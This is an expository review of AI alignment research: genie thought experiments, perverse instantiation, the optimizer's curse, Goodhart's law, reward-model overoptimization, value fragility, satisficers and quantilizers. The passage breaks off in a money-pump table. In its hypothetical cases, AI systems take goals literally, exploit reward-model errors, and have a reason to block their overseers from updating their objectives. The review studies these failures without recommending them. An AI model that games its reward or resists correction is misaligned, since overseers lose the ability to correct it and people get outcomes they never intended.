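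A machine built to follow hedonistic utilitarianism would try to maximize pleasure, and might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. Defining pleasure more precisely doesn't help much. Some neuroscientists describe it as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation. Under that definition, the machine could rewire people to feel the maximum gloss while lying motionless. If "pleasure" covers any reward signal, the machine could build trillions of small minds and set each one's reward signal to its highest number.

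A machine told to minimize suffering, as negative utilitarianism prescribes, would kill everyone painlessly. If it were told to satisfy human desires, changing the desires might be easier, because each person's desires contradict each other and often conflict with other people's.

Rules don't do any better. If programmers add a rule outside the machine's goals, the machine treats it as an obstacle and removes it, or builds another machine without it. For this point, Muehlhauser and Helm cited Stephen Omohundro's work on the drives that almost any goal produces. A rule inside the goals, such as "do not harm humans", needs a definition of harm, and defining harm as pain in the nervous system runs into the same problem as pleasure.

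They also rejected learning ethics from examples. In a well-known story, which may be a legend, the army trained a neural network to spot tanks in a forest, but it learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones because the photographs with tanks were all taken in sunshine. They drew the general lesson that goal systems "must be explicit to be safe". The story shows a danger in learning from examples, but it doesn't show that explicit goals are safer, and the explicit theories they had just tried had failed too. They admitted they couldn't show that every moral theory would fail.

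The disasters also depend on the genie being a maximizer, a property they didn't list, so it never stops at a world that is merely much happier than ours. Their review of brain research gives some reason to question whether intelligence requires maximizing. They reported that primates sometimes choose the action with the highest expected value, but in other situations take the first action to pass a threshold.

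In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Helm set aside "today's reinforcement learning agents". They reasoned that such an agent might hijack its reward, and might never become superintelligent because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect its own hardware. They meant a future AI with a utility function that assigns value to states of affairs, and they cited Dewey and Hibbard for the idea. Their thought experiment assumes a machine that runs on a utility function, so it can't show that capable machines will run on one.

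### Perverse instantiation

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these stories to a much wider audience and named the failure "perverse instantiation", in which a superintelligence satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who defined it. If the goal is to make people smile, the AI paralyzes their facial muscles into permanent smiles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles directly, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If the goal is to make people happy, it implants electrodes in their pleasure centers.

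Bostrom wrote that the AI might well realize its programmers had meant something else, but that its goal was to make people happy, not to do what they had meant. His AI is literal only in what it pursues, whereas Muehlhauser and Helm described a genie that recognizes nothing but precise specifications.

### Solving the problem with infinite computing power first

These thought experiments give the machine more power than any real computer will have. MIRI's researchers defended this method, which they called unbounded analysis. The aim is to first find a program that would behave well on an impossibly large computer, and only then one that would run on a real machine.

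They justified the method with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He was right that a person was hidden inside, but he also claimed that no machine could play chess, because one move doesn't necessarily follow from another, as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of all legal games, which is finite because a game ends in a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. No computer could search the whole tree, but Shannon, unlike Poe, understood what a chess program had to do. Even so, it took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion.

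On this view, alignment researchers were in Poe's position, since nobody could write a program that would be a good AI even with unlimited computing power. By the same reasoning, AIXI was so important to them because Hutter had specified an agent completely, so they could show exactly how its goals would go wrong for the first time.

Defenders of the method knew that some mistakes would go unnoticed because nobody can run the programs, and that a simplification might remove the part that made a problem hard. For example, one of MIRI's problems was how an agent could trust an improved version of itself. This is trivial if the agent can simulate its successor exactly, but then the successor can't be more complex than the agent. MIRI therefore added the requirement that the agent approve its successor without predicting everything it will do.

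Those precautions don't address a weakness in the chess comparison. The argument that a problem unsolved with infinite computing power can't be solved with less depends on extra power never making things worse. That holds in chess, where the rules define winning exactly, but in alignment the goal may contain errors, and extra power helps the machine find them.

The argument still holds in a narrow sense, because a safe program that limits its own search would also be safe on an infinite computer, where it would leave the spare power unused. But AIXI and the genies use all the power they have. A goal could be good enough for a machine that compares a thousand ordinary plans and disastrous for one that compares every possible plan, so a goal that fails in the unlimited case may still work for the limited machine. The best reply, which underlies Yudkowsky's 2001 rule, is that AIs will become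 more powerful, so a goal that is safe only at one level of ability will eventually fail. That is a prediction about how AI will develop, and the chess example doesn't support it.

### Pointing at values instead of listing them

If no one can list human values, a designer can try to specify a procedure that finds them. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed one such procedure, coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what humanity would want under better conditions ("our wish if we knew more, thought faster") and act where those wishes agree. Muehlhauser and Helm recommended research on this family of ideas. They thought extrapolation might remove contradictions within a person's desires and bring different people's desires closer together. For instance, two people who worship different gods may come to want more similar things if both learn that neither god exists.

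They acknowledged that someone still has to decide whose values to extrapolate and by what method, and that nobody knows how far people's values would converge or how much a small error in the procedure would matter. So the designer no longer has to list every value but still has to specify the procedure exactly.

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records how this shaped MIRI's plans in October 2013. Yudkowsky said a project would need to work on safety from the ground up, and that he knew of no technique for turning an arbitrary powerful system into a Friendly one. Muehlhauser thought the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", whose architecture would be very different from that of a system designed for safety.

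The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt doubted that safety had to come first, and thought that more technical work on safety would let developers add it later. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, pointed out that learned perception systems were also opaque, and doubted that an AI using them would necessarily be dangerous. Yudkowsky accepted a learned vision module but worried much more about parts that choose actions or let the system modify itself.

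Part of this disagreement was about evidence from testing. Steinhardt pointed to the robustness of brains, and doubted that an algorithm that had suggested good policies 10,000 times would suddenly suggest something terrible. Yudkowsky answered that the problem was a change of context, because becoming superintelligent would change conditions that no test had varied. He trusted statistics when the cases were alike. If a thousand independent draws from a barrel go well, for example, the next has less than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. His point about untested conditions is a better reason for wanting guarantees than the genie stories, because it doesn't require the machine to take instructions literally.

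MIRI's technical agenda, which Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote at the end of 2014, included value specification as one of its main areas, alongside reliable agent designs and tolerance of errors. Soares developed it in *The Value Learning Problem*, written in 2015 and published in 2016. He argued that people can't specify valuable goals directly and that a system should learn them from labeled examples. If every example of a good outcome shows smiling people, the examples don't determine whether the smiles matter or the happiness behind them, and a powerful system could produce one without the other. Soares wanted a system that would detect this kind of ambiguity and ask its operators about it. His approach also required a solution to ontology identification, so that the labels would keep their meaning when the system's model of the world changed.

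### Would a clever machine misread its goal?

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, attacked the assumption that a machine would take its goal literally. He argued that a machine unable to tell "maximize human pleasure" from "put all humans on an intravenous dopamine drip" would also misunderstand most other subtle things, and so would never become powerful enough to be a threat.

Hibbard had similarly objected to criticism of his own proposal, in which an AI would learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled imagining such an AI filling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognize expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by microscopic pictures.

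Defenders of the Friendly AI view answered Loosemore that understanding a wish doesn't make an agent care about it. A superintelligence might know that its makers would be horrified by the dopamine drip and still choose it, because its utility function counts pleasure and not its makers' intentions. This is an argument against the claim that a machine smart enough to be dangerous would be too smart to follow its goal literally.

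The obvious next proposal was to give the machine the goal "do what we mean". Defenders of exact specification replied that programmers would have to write this goal into an early version of the AI, before it was clever enough to work out what the phrase means, and that the AI would still follow their crude version after it became clever. This argument was strong for a machine that starts with a written goal and then improves itself. It is weaker for language models, because developers first train them on enormous amounts of text and shape their behavior afterwards, when the models can already interpret the instruction. Even so, training may fail to make a model act on what it understands.

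The reply assumes that a machine keeps its goals separate from its knowledge, so that learning more about what people meant leaves the goals unchanged. Loosemore thought that a truly intelligent system would notice that its goals differed from what people meant and treat the difference as a mistake. A utility maximizer keeps goals and knowledge separate by definition, because its beliefs supply the probabilities and its utility function supplies the scores. The reply is therefore correct for a maximizer, and Loosemore's objection could succeed only for a different kind of machine. Neither side showed which kind people would build.

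### Did anyone mean a hand-written goal?

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that specifying human values looked easier than MIRI's early writing had suggested, since language models could already judge fairly well what people want. Yudkowsky replied that this misread the older work. In May 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that the essay was about how complex human values are, which affects how much people have to get an AI to *want*. He said it had never claimed that a superintelligence would find those values hard to predict or understand.

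He is right about prediction, since the essay's device isn't intelligent and has no understanding that could fail. But the essay also discusses more intelligent genies and argues that the only safe one shares all of your criteria for judgment. Readers could reasonably take it as an argument about AI and the difficulty of supplying the right criteria. If a language model can now supply much of that judgment, part of the difficulty has shrunk, although developers still have to make a powerful system act on it.

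The charge that early writers expected programmers to type in a complete morality is mostly unfair to Yudkowsky. In 2001 he rejected goals that were correct by definition, and in 2011 he recommended learning from people. Hibbard's smile detector was a learned classifier. In *The Value Loading Problem* (2015), Yudkowsky still worried that an algorithm might learn the wrong values from examples. The charge fits Muehlhauser and Helm better, because their genie accepts only precise specifications and they wrote that the lesson was that goals must be explicit.

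Yudkowsky later said that even the paperclip maximizer, the field's most famous example, was about a goal that arises by accident inside an AI. In the popular version, a factory owner asks for paperclips and gets far too many. If the goal arose by accident, a more careful request would have made no difference, because nobody asked for paperclips. The developers would have needed to control which goal their training produced. This problem does not arise with the Golem Genie, which takes whatever principles it is given.

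## Why maximizing a flawed score goes wrong, and attempts to limit it

The Friendly AI writers used stories to show that a strong search finds the errors in a goal. Statistical methods can calculate how much damage those errors do, which depends heavily on the kind of error. For some kinds, a stronger search keeps finding better plans.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies the problem for business decisions. Suppose an analyst estimates the value of three projects, all really worth 0, and each estimate is off by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The analyst picks the project with the highest estimate. The highest of three such estimates averages 0.85, so on average the analyst expects 0.85 and gets 0. With ten projects, the average disappointment is 1.54. Each estimate is right on average, but picking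 the highest creates a bias because an estimate that happens to be too high is more likely to be picked.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that works for any unbiased estimates. Call the chosen project c and the truly best project b. Then

estimate(c) − value(c) ≥ estimate(c) − value(b) ≥ estimate(b) − value(b)

The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as c, and the second because c has the highest estimate. The last quantity averages 0 because the estimates are unbiased, so the disappointment on the left averages at least 0.

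The disappointment shrinks when the projects' true values differ, because errors then change the choice less often. Smith and Winkler first reported an average disappointment of 0.22 for three projects with true values of −1, 0 and 1, but corrected it to 0.54 in 2007 after finding an error in their simulation. Errors that all the estimates share do less damage, because they don't affect the ranking.

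These examples show that the chosen plan will be worse than it looks, but not whether choosing by estimate helps. To find out, suppose the plans differ in value, with each plan's true value V and error E drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The agent sees only the score U = V + E for each of n plans and picks the plan with the highest score.

The variances of V and E add, so U has variance 2 and standard deviation √2. If mₙ is the average of the highest of n standard normal draws, the highest score averages √2 × mₙ. V and E have the same distribution and are added with equal weight, so on average each makes up half of any given score. The chosen plan's true value therefore averages √2 × mₙ / 2 = mₙ / √2, and so does its error.

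| Plans compared | mₙ | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true value | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

The plans have an average true value of 0. Searching a million plans instead of ten triples the error in the winning plan's score, as the optimizer's curse predicts, but also triples that plan's true value. An agent with this kind of noisy score should search as widely as it can.

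Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as noisy evidence and combining it with prior expectations. In the example, the agent should halve every score. This removes the disappointment but doesn't change the agent's choice, because all the scores shrink by the same proportion. The choice can change when some scores are noisier than others. If the error has standard deviation s, the expected true value is U / (1 + s²). A plan that scores 3 with s = 1 therefore has an expected true value of 1.5, higher than the 0.4 of a plan that scores 4 with s = 3. In 2011, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* brought this remedy to LessWrong, a forum where much of the early alignment discussion took place.

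Ben-Haim asks where the remedy's probabilities come from. An agent searching a huge plan space would need to know how unreliable its score is for plans unlike any people have tried, which are the plans where mistakes matter most.

### When large errors are not rare enough

The reassuring result depends on the shape of the error distribution, especially on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. The normal distribution has a light tail, and a standard normal draw exceeds 10 less than once in 10²³ tries. An error that is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x³ has a heavy tail, and it exceeds 10 once in a thousand tries.

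This changes how plans reach high scores. With two normal variables, the most likely way to score 10 is for value and error to contribute about 5 each. With the heavy-tailed error, an error above 10 has a probability of 1/1,000. Getting 5 from each would take a value above 5, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million, and an error above 5, which has a probability of 1/125. A large error alone is more than 400,000 times as likely as that combination, so almost every plan that scores 10 does so because of a large error and has an ordinary true value. The next table gives the average true value of all plans whose score reaches a cutoff.

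| Score at least | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With the heavy-tailed error, a moderate cutoff helps, but a high one loses nearly all the benefit. The best score is typically around 10 among a thousand plans and around 100 among a million, so the wider search finds a worse plan.

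Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved the general result. As the cutoff rises, the average true value of the plans above it falls back to the average of all plans, under these conditions:

- The error and the true value are independent, and the true value has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. It means that when two errors add up to something very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
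- The true value has a tail lighter than the error's by a clear margin. For some power p above 1, the probability that V exceeds t, multiplied by tᵖ, becomes negligible compared with the probability that the error exceeds t.

However, they also proved that the average true value grows without limit as the cutoff rises when the value has no upper limit, the error is independent of the value, and the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential, as the normal distribution's does.

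The word "catastrophic" in their title means that the selected plans are no better or worse than plans picked without looking at the score, so all the optimization is wasted. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of Goodhart's law and reserve the strong form for cases in which more optimization does harm. They also prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the score and the true value. The disasters in the Friendly AI stories are of the strong form, which large random errors alone do not produce. It requires something more, such as errors that tend to be largest where the true value is lowest.

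Kwa and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. Developers fit a reward model to people's judgments of answers, then adjust the language model to earn a high reward. To keep the language model from exploiting mistakes in the reward model, they penalize it for moving away from the original model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model makes each output than the original model does.

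This penalty fails when rewards have a heavy tail. With the 1/x³ tail, one output in 10⁹ earns a reward above 1,000. If the new model produces such outputs 1% of the time, its average reward rises by at least about 10, while the divergence is only about 0.15. If it instead produces an output with a reward above a million once in 100,000 tries, the average rises by at least as much and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. The new model is then almost identical to the old one and does almost exactly as much good, but it earns a much higher reward.

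Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models, one small and one medium-sized, and neither looked like this. Among other tests, they had a language model write 16,000 short texts, whose rewards looked roughly normally distributed. One test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. A language model that used the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.026 in average reward, at a divergence of more than 13. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, so it can't rule out extreme rewards elsewhere.

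Optimizing against such reward models is not safe, though it should be if only the tails mattered. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that pushing hard on a small reward model eventually made answers worse by the measure that stood in for true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are not independent, and they give an example of how dependence can undo the good result. Suppose only plans with a true value between −1 and 1 have any error, with a standard deviation of 2. The very highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre plans, because a large error is much more common than an equally large true value. (They give the limit of the average true value as 0. It is actually 1, because a plan with a true value near 1 needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same score, but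 the average still stops growing.) *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence.

### Four ways a measure fails

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four reasons why a measure stops tracking a goal, one of which is random error.

Regressional Goodhart is the optimizer's curse. Selecting for a noisy measure also selects for noise, as when a basketball coach drafts players on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid it. *Embedded Agency* treats it as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to handle, because a Bayesian correction can address it.

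In extremal Goodhart, strong selection reaches cases where the usual relationship no longer holds. Measured wind speed predicts wind damage well until the wind exceeds what the instrument can handle, after which the readings may be too low. Someone who learned the relationship on ordinary days has no data on such extreme winds. This form most resembles the genie stories, since a world of motionless people with maximal pleasure is far outside anything people had in mind when they called pleasure good.

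Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what it measures. For example, a teacher can alter the grades in the register without teaching anyone anything. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that if informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favor length, and a language model can then earn more reward by padding its answers.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with aims of its own. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. Gao, Schulman and Hilton said that the models in their 2022 experiments were not powerful enough for adversarial Goodhart, and that their results might not hold for models that were.

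The first three failures can occur when an argmax agent maximizes its own score. The fourth can also occur, even without malice, if the score comes from a person or program that the agent can mislead. Alex Turner later used the optimizer's curse to argue against building any agent that aims for high scores from an evaluator.

### Leaving out something people value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when an objective is accurate about some things people value but omits others. In their model, the world has L attributes, each with a minimum value, and people's utility rises with each attribute. A constraint limits the possible combinations, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another. People give a robot a proxy objective that depends on fewer than L of the attributes, and the robot increases it as far as possible.

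Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four attributes can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement, so suppose the proxy is the sum of those two. Here is one way optimization could proceed, with invented starting values and a minimum of 0 for each attribute.

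| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Maximizing the proxy helps at first, since the site begins with little revenue or engagement. Further optimization then reduces diversity and well-being until none of either is left. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because the optimizer could give up any remaining amount to slightly increase an attribute in the proxy.

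Losing all of an omitted attribute isn't always a disaster, and the final loss in the table is modest. The paper's main theorem gives a condition under which the loss can grow without limit. The condition is that, for any level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact, which here means that it doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. If this holds and some omitted attribute can fall far enough, maximizing any proxy that leaves out an attribute eventually pushes utility below any given level, however the robot searches. The condition is typical when each further unit of an attribute adds less utility or requires giving up more of the others.

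The condition can fail if, for example, people value two attributes equally and can always exchange them one for one, with a total of 10. A robot that raises the first forever and lowers the second by the same amount never reduces utility. People rarely see the things they value as perfectly interchangeable, so this exception offers limited reassurance. A more important limit is that the theorem assumes the robot's objective ignores some attribute completely and is never replaced.

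Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining utility by revising the objective as the world changes, provided the robot never wastes resources and moves slowly compared with how often people intervene. If the robot can also hold every omitted attribute constant, this process reaches the best possible state. Each revision should reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity, defined as the utility an attribute adds per unit of the shared constraint it uses up. At the start of their example, revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 1/2, against 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so a proxy that rewards revenue and engagement rewards the right things. At the middle stage all four sensitivities are equal, and people should switch the robot off.

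In this model, an incomplete objective is good enough when people can update it. The proof assumes that the robot won't interfere with updates, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, but a robot that maximizes the current proxy has a reason to prevent them.

### A 2026 model of fragile value

An objective that leaves nothing out can fail too. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) turn Yudkowsky's 2009 claim that value is fragile into theorems. In their model, researchers train an agent until its value function passes a test of similarity to the human one, then let the agent optimize the world. They ask whether a function that passes could still be catastrophic, meaning that optimizing it hard enough brings human value down to its worst possible level.

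The model covers more than argmax. An optimizer is any process that starts from a probability distribution over world states and, as its power grows, shifts probability toward the states the agent values most. In the limit of infinite power, all the probability is on states with the highest or nearly highest value. A function counts as catastrophic only if it leads to the worst outcome for every such optimizer and every starting distribution that gives all states some chance.

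In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of states, and the test limits the fraction of them on which the agent and humans may disagree. If humans rate no state as perfect, a catastrophic function can pass any test that allows even one disagreement. An agent that controls two railway switches has four options.

| Setting of the switches | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
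| Second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| First train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four states but still crashes the trains. With twenty switches there are about a million settings, and the test would have to rule out even a single error among them. If humans rate some states as perfect, the test can be looser, because a function that is sure to lead to disaster must also be wrong about every perfect state.

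The theorem concerns unlimited power, and the same flawed function behaves differently when the optimizer has less. Cross and colleagues give the example of a Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × value) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number k measures the optimizer's power. Suppose that a crash starts with a probability of one in a million and the other three settings share the rest equally.

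| Power k | Chance of a crash | Average human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.0007% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.04% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 6% | 0.84 |
| 200 | 99.9% | less than 0.001 |

Up to k = 50 the agent only gets better at its job, and someone watching the trains would have no reason to worry.

The other two versions make the test stricter in different ways. In one, states of the world form a continuum, and the value functions have to be continuous. Even so, for any test that tolerates some disagreement, there is a catastrophic function that passes it. The proof adds a very narrow spike to the human function at the worst state. If the spike is thin enough, a test that samples states will almost never land on it.

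In the other case, the agent cares about every attribute that humans care about, but may exchange them at different rates. A restaurant's agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could still serve as many cheap meals as possible and let satisfaction fall to nothing. Cross and colleagues prove that such an agent can bring human value down to a given level exactly when some efficient state, meaning one where no attribute can rise without another falling, is that bad for humans. This answers the objection, which they credit to Neth (2026), that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only proxies that leave something out. So even a complete list of human values is not enough without the right weights.

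These theorems show that catastrophic functions exist, but Cross and colleagues are clear that the theorems don't show how likely training is to produce one. The spike is an odd function, and they expect natural functions that pass a strict test to be mostly well aligned. Estimating the danger would require a theory of what value functions training tends to produce, which they leave for future work.

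The model also assumes the disputed part of the argument. Its agent has a single value function over states of the world, keeps it after deployment, and concentrates without limit on the states it values most. Under those assumptions, only the agent's favorite state counts in the end, even if the agent is right about almost everything. An agent whose selection stops at some fixed strength doesn't meet the definition of an optimizer, so the theorems don't apply to it. Cross and colleagues recommend developing such agents.

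Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make a similar recommendation for different reasons. They argue that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization because training never produces exactly the behavior the objective specifies, the objective never captures exactly what developers want, and nobody can locate in advance the point where more optimization starts to do harm. The railway example fits their worry, but if nobody can locate that point, it is also hard to know where to set the limit.

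### Satisficing

The simplest way to weaken a maximizer is to make it a satisficer, which accepts any plan whose score reaches a fixed target. This fixes one of the faults Soares found in the enchanted broom. A broom that only needs to be 99% sure the cauldron is full has no reason to keep fetching water once it reaches that confidence.

But a satisficer accepts any plan that meets its target, including extreme ones. If the diamond agent's target is 500 grams, the small factory passes with a score of 550, and diverting the city's electricity passes with 1,200. Building a second machine that maximizes diamonds would also pass. Nothing in the satisficing rule makes the agent prefer the factory, so the outcome depends entirely on the order in which it considers its plans.

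A satisficer could choose at random among the plans that meet its target. Kwa and colleagues note that their cutoff model describes such an agent, so its results apply here. A satisficer with a modest target can do well even when the errors have heavy tails, as the first rows of the cutoff table show. But if the task is hard and the target has to be high, most of the plans that reach it do so because of errors in their scores. The rule also doesn't specify which probability distribution to use for the random choice.

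Ben-Haim proposes a more careful version, in which the decision maker picks the plan that could miss its score by the most, relative to its typical error, and still meet the target. Suppose the target is 5. Plan A scores 10 with a typical error of about 4, so it could fall short by (10 − 5)/4 = 1.25 typical errors and still meet the target. Plan B scores 7 with a typical error of about 1, so it could fall short by 2 typical errors, and the decision maker picks Plan B. This penalizes extravagant plans if someone knows how unreliable their scores are. As with the Bayesian remedy, that is hard to know for plans that nobody has tried.

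### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an alternative to the maximizer, called a quantilizer, that doesn't require anyone to know where the score's errors are. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced it with the example of a maximizer that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which gives a probability to every plan, such as the probability that a competent person would choose it. The designer picks a fraction q. The agent ranks plans by score and keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks toward 0 it approaches a maximizer restricted to plans to which the base distribution gives nonzero probability.

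Suppose human engineers asked to make diamonds would run one press about 90% of the time, build the factory 10% of the time, and divert the city's electricity once in a million. With q = 0.01, the top 1% contains the diversion, which has the highest score, and the factory fills the rest. The agent therefore diverts the electricity with probability 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001 and builds the factory the other 99.99% of the time. Its expected output is about 550 grams, compared with about 138 for the engineers. The maximizer, with the same flawed score, would divert the electricity every time.

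The general guarantee has a short proof. Let B(a) be the base probability of plan a, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Plans outside the top fraction have Q(a) = 0. Plans inside it have Q(a) = B(a)/q, or less if they are on the boundary. So Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q for every plan. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, including costs that nobody thought of when writing the score. Then

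expected cost = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ [B(a)/q] × c(a) = (1/q) × (expected cost under the base distribution)

If the cost is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of a disaster. With q = 0.01 and a base probability of one in a million, the quantilizer's probability of causing a disaster is at most 1 in 10,000 per run. The diamond example reaches this bound because the disaster has the highest score. If disasters are no more common among high-scoring plans than among others, their probability doesn't rise.

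The agent doesn't need to recognize a disaster for the proof to hold. Quantilization limits the ratio Q(a)/B(a), and the KL penalty does not. In the language-model example, the probability of certain outputs rose from one in 10⁹ to 1%, a factor of ten million, at a divergence of only 0.15. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can't raise the probability of anything by more than a factor of 100. *When to use quantilization* recounts Taylor's proof that, for a given limit on this ratio, no other rule achieves a higher expected score. If every plan has a maximum probability, the best an agent can do is give the highest-scoring plan its maximum, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

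A similar limit applies to the table of normal errors. If an agent draws n plans from a base distribution and takes the best, its probability of choosing any given plan is at most n times the probability of drawing that plan once. Its expected harm is therefore at most n times that of a single draw. Searching a thousand ordinary plans gives the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000. The guarantee disappears only when n grows without limit, as it does for an agent that searches the whole plan space.

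Safety then depends on the base distribution. It must already be safe, because the bound on the agent's risk is a multiple of the distribution's own risk. A 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster is tolerable for an agent that runs once, but 10,000 independent runs would give a 63% chance of at least one disaster. The distribution also has to cover whole plans, because a series of ordinary decisions can combine into something no person would do. If an agent quantilizes three successive decisions separately with q = 0.01, each can multiply the risk by 100. Together they can multiply it by a million, so a one-in-a-million disaster could become a certainty.

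Most importantly, the base distribution has to include good plans often enough. If one engineer in a hundred would find a good solution, q = 0.01 is about right. But if a person's plan to cure a disease would succeed once in a trillion tries, the quantilizer would need a q of about one in a trillion to succeed reliably, and its bound would then allow the risk of a disaster to rise a trillionfold. Quantilizers therefore work best for tasks that people could already do, at least occasionally, while the early writers worried most about machines that would do things no person could.

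## Must a capable AI be a maximizer? The dispute over coherence theorems

Building an AI as a satisficer or quantilizer helps only if a capable AI can remain one. Several early writers argued that it couldn't, because an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility makes predictable mistakes, and a sufficiently capable agent will stop making them. They concluded that engineers will end up with a maximizer whatever they set out to build. The argument starts from a 1940s theorem about preferences.

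### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied choices between lotteries. A lottery is an option with uncertain results, such as a 30% chance of an apple and a 70% chance of a pear. (A certain result counts as a lottery too, with a probability of 100%.) Their theorem applies to an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms for all lotteries X, Y and Z:

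- Completeness: the agent prefers X to Y, prefers Y to X, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise to one that gives Y with probability p and Z otherwise.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y.

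The theorem states that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The proof builds the utility function from the agent's own choices. Suppose an agent likes apples best, then pears, then quinces. Let the apple have a utility of 1 and the quince 0. The pear's utility is then the chance of an apple at which the agent is indifferent between a pear and a gamble on getting an apple or a quince. If that chance is 80%, the pear has a utility of 0.8. These utilities predict the agent's other choices. For example, a lottery with a 30% chance of an apple, 50% of a pear and 20% of a quince has an expected utility of 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, so the agent would rather have a pear for certain.

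The utility function compactly describes the agent's preferences. With 100 possible outcomes there are 4,950 pairs to compare and infinitely many lotteries, but 100 numbers are enough to predict every choice. The theorem doesn't require the agent to calculate with those numbers or even to know them.

### A money pump

The usual argument for the axioms is that agents who violate them can lose things they value and get nothing in return. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. The agent starts with an apple and 30 coins, and a trader charges one coin per swap. The agent cares enough about each improvement to pay.

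| Trade | Fruit | Coins left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Apple | 30 |
| Apple for quince | Quince | 29 |
| Quince for pear | Pear | 28 |
| Pear for apple | Apple | 27 |

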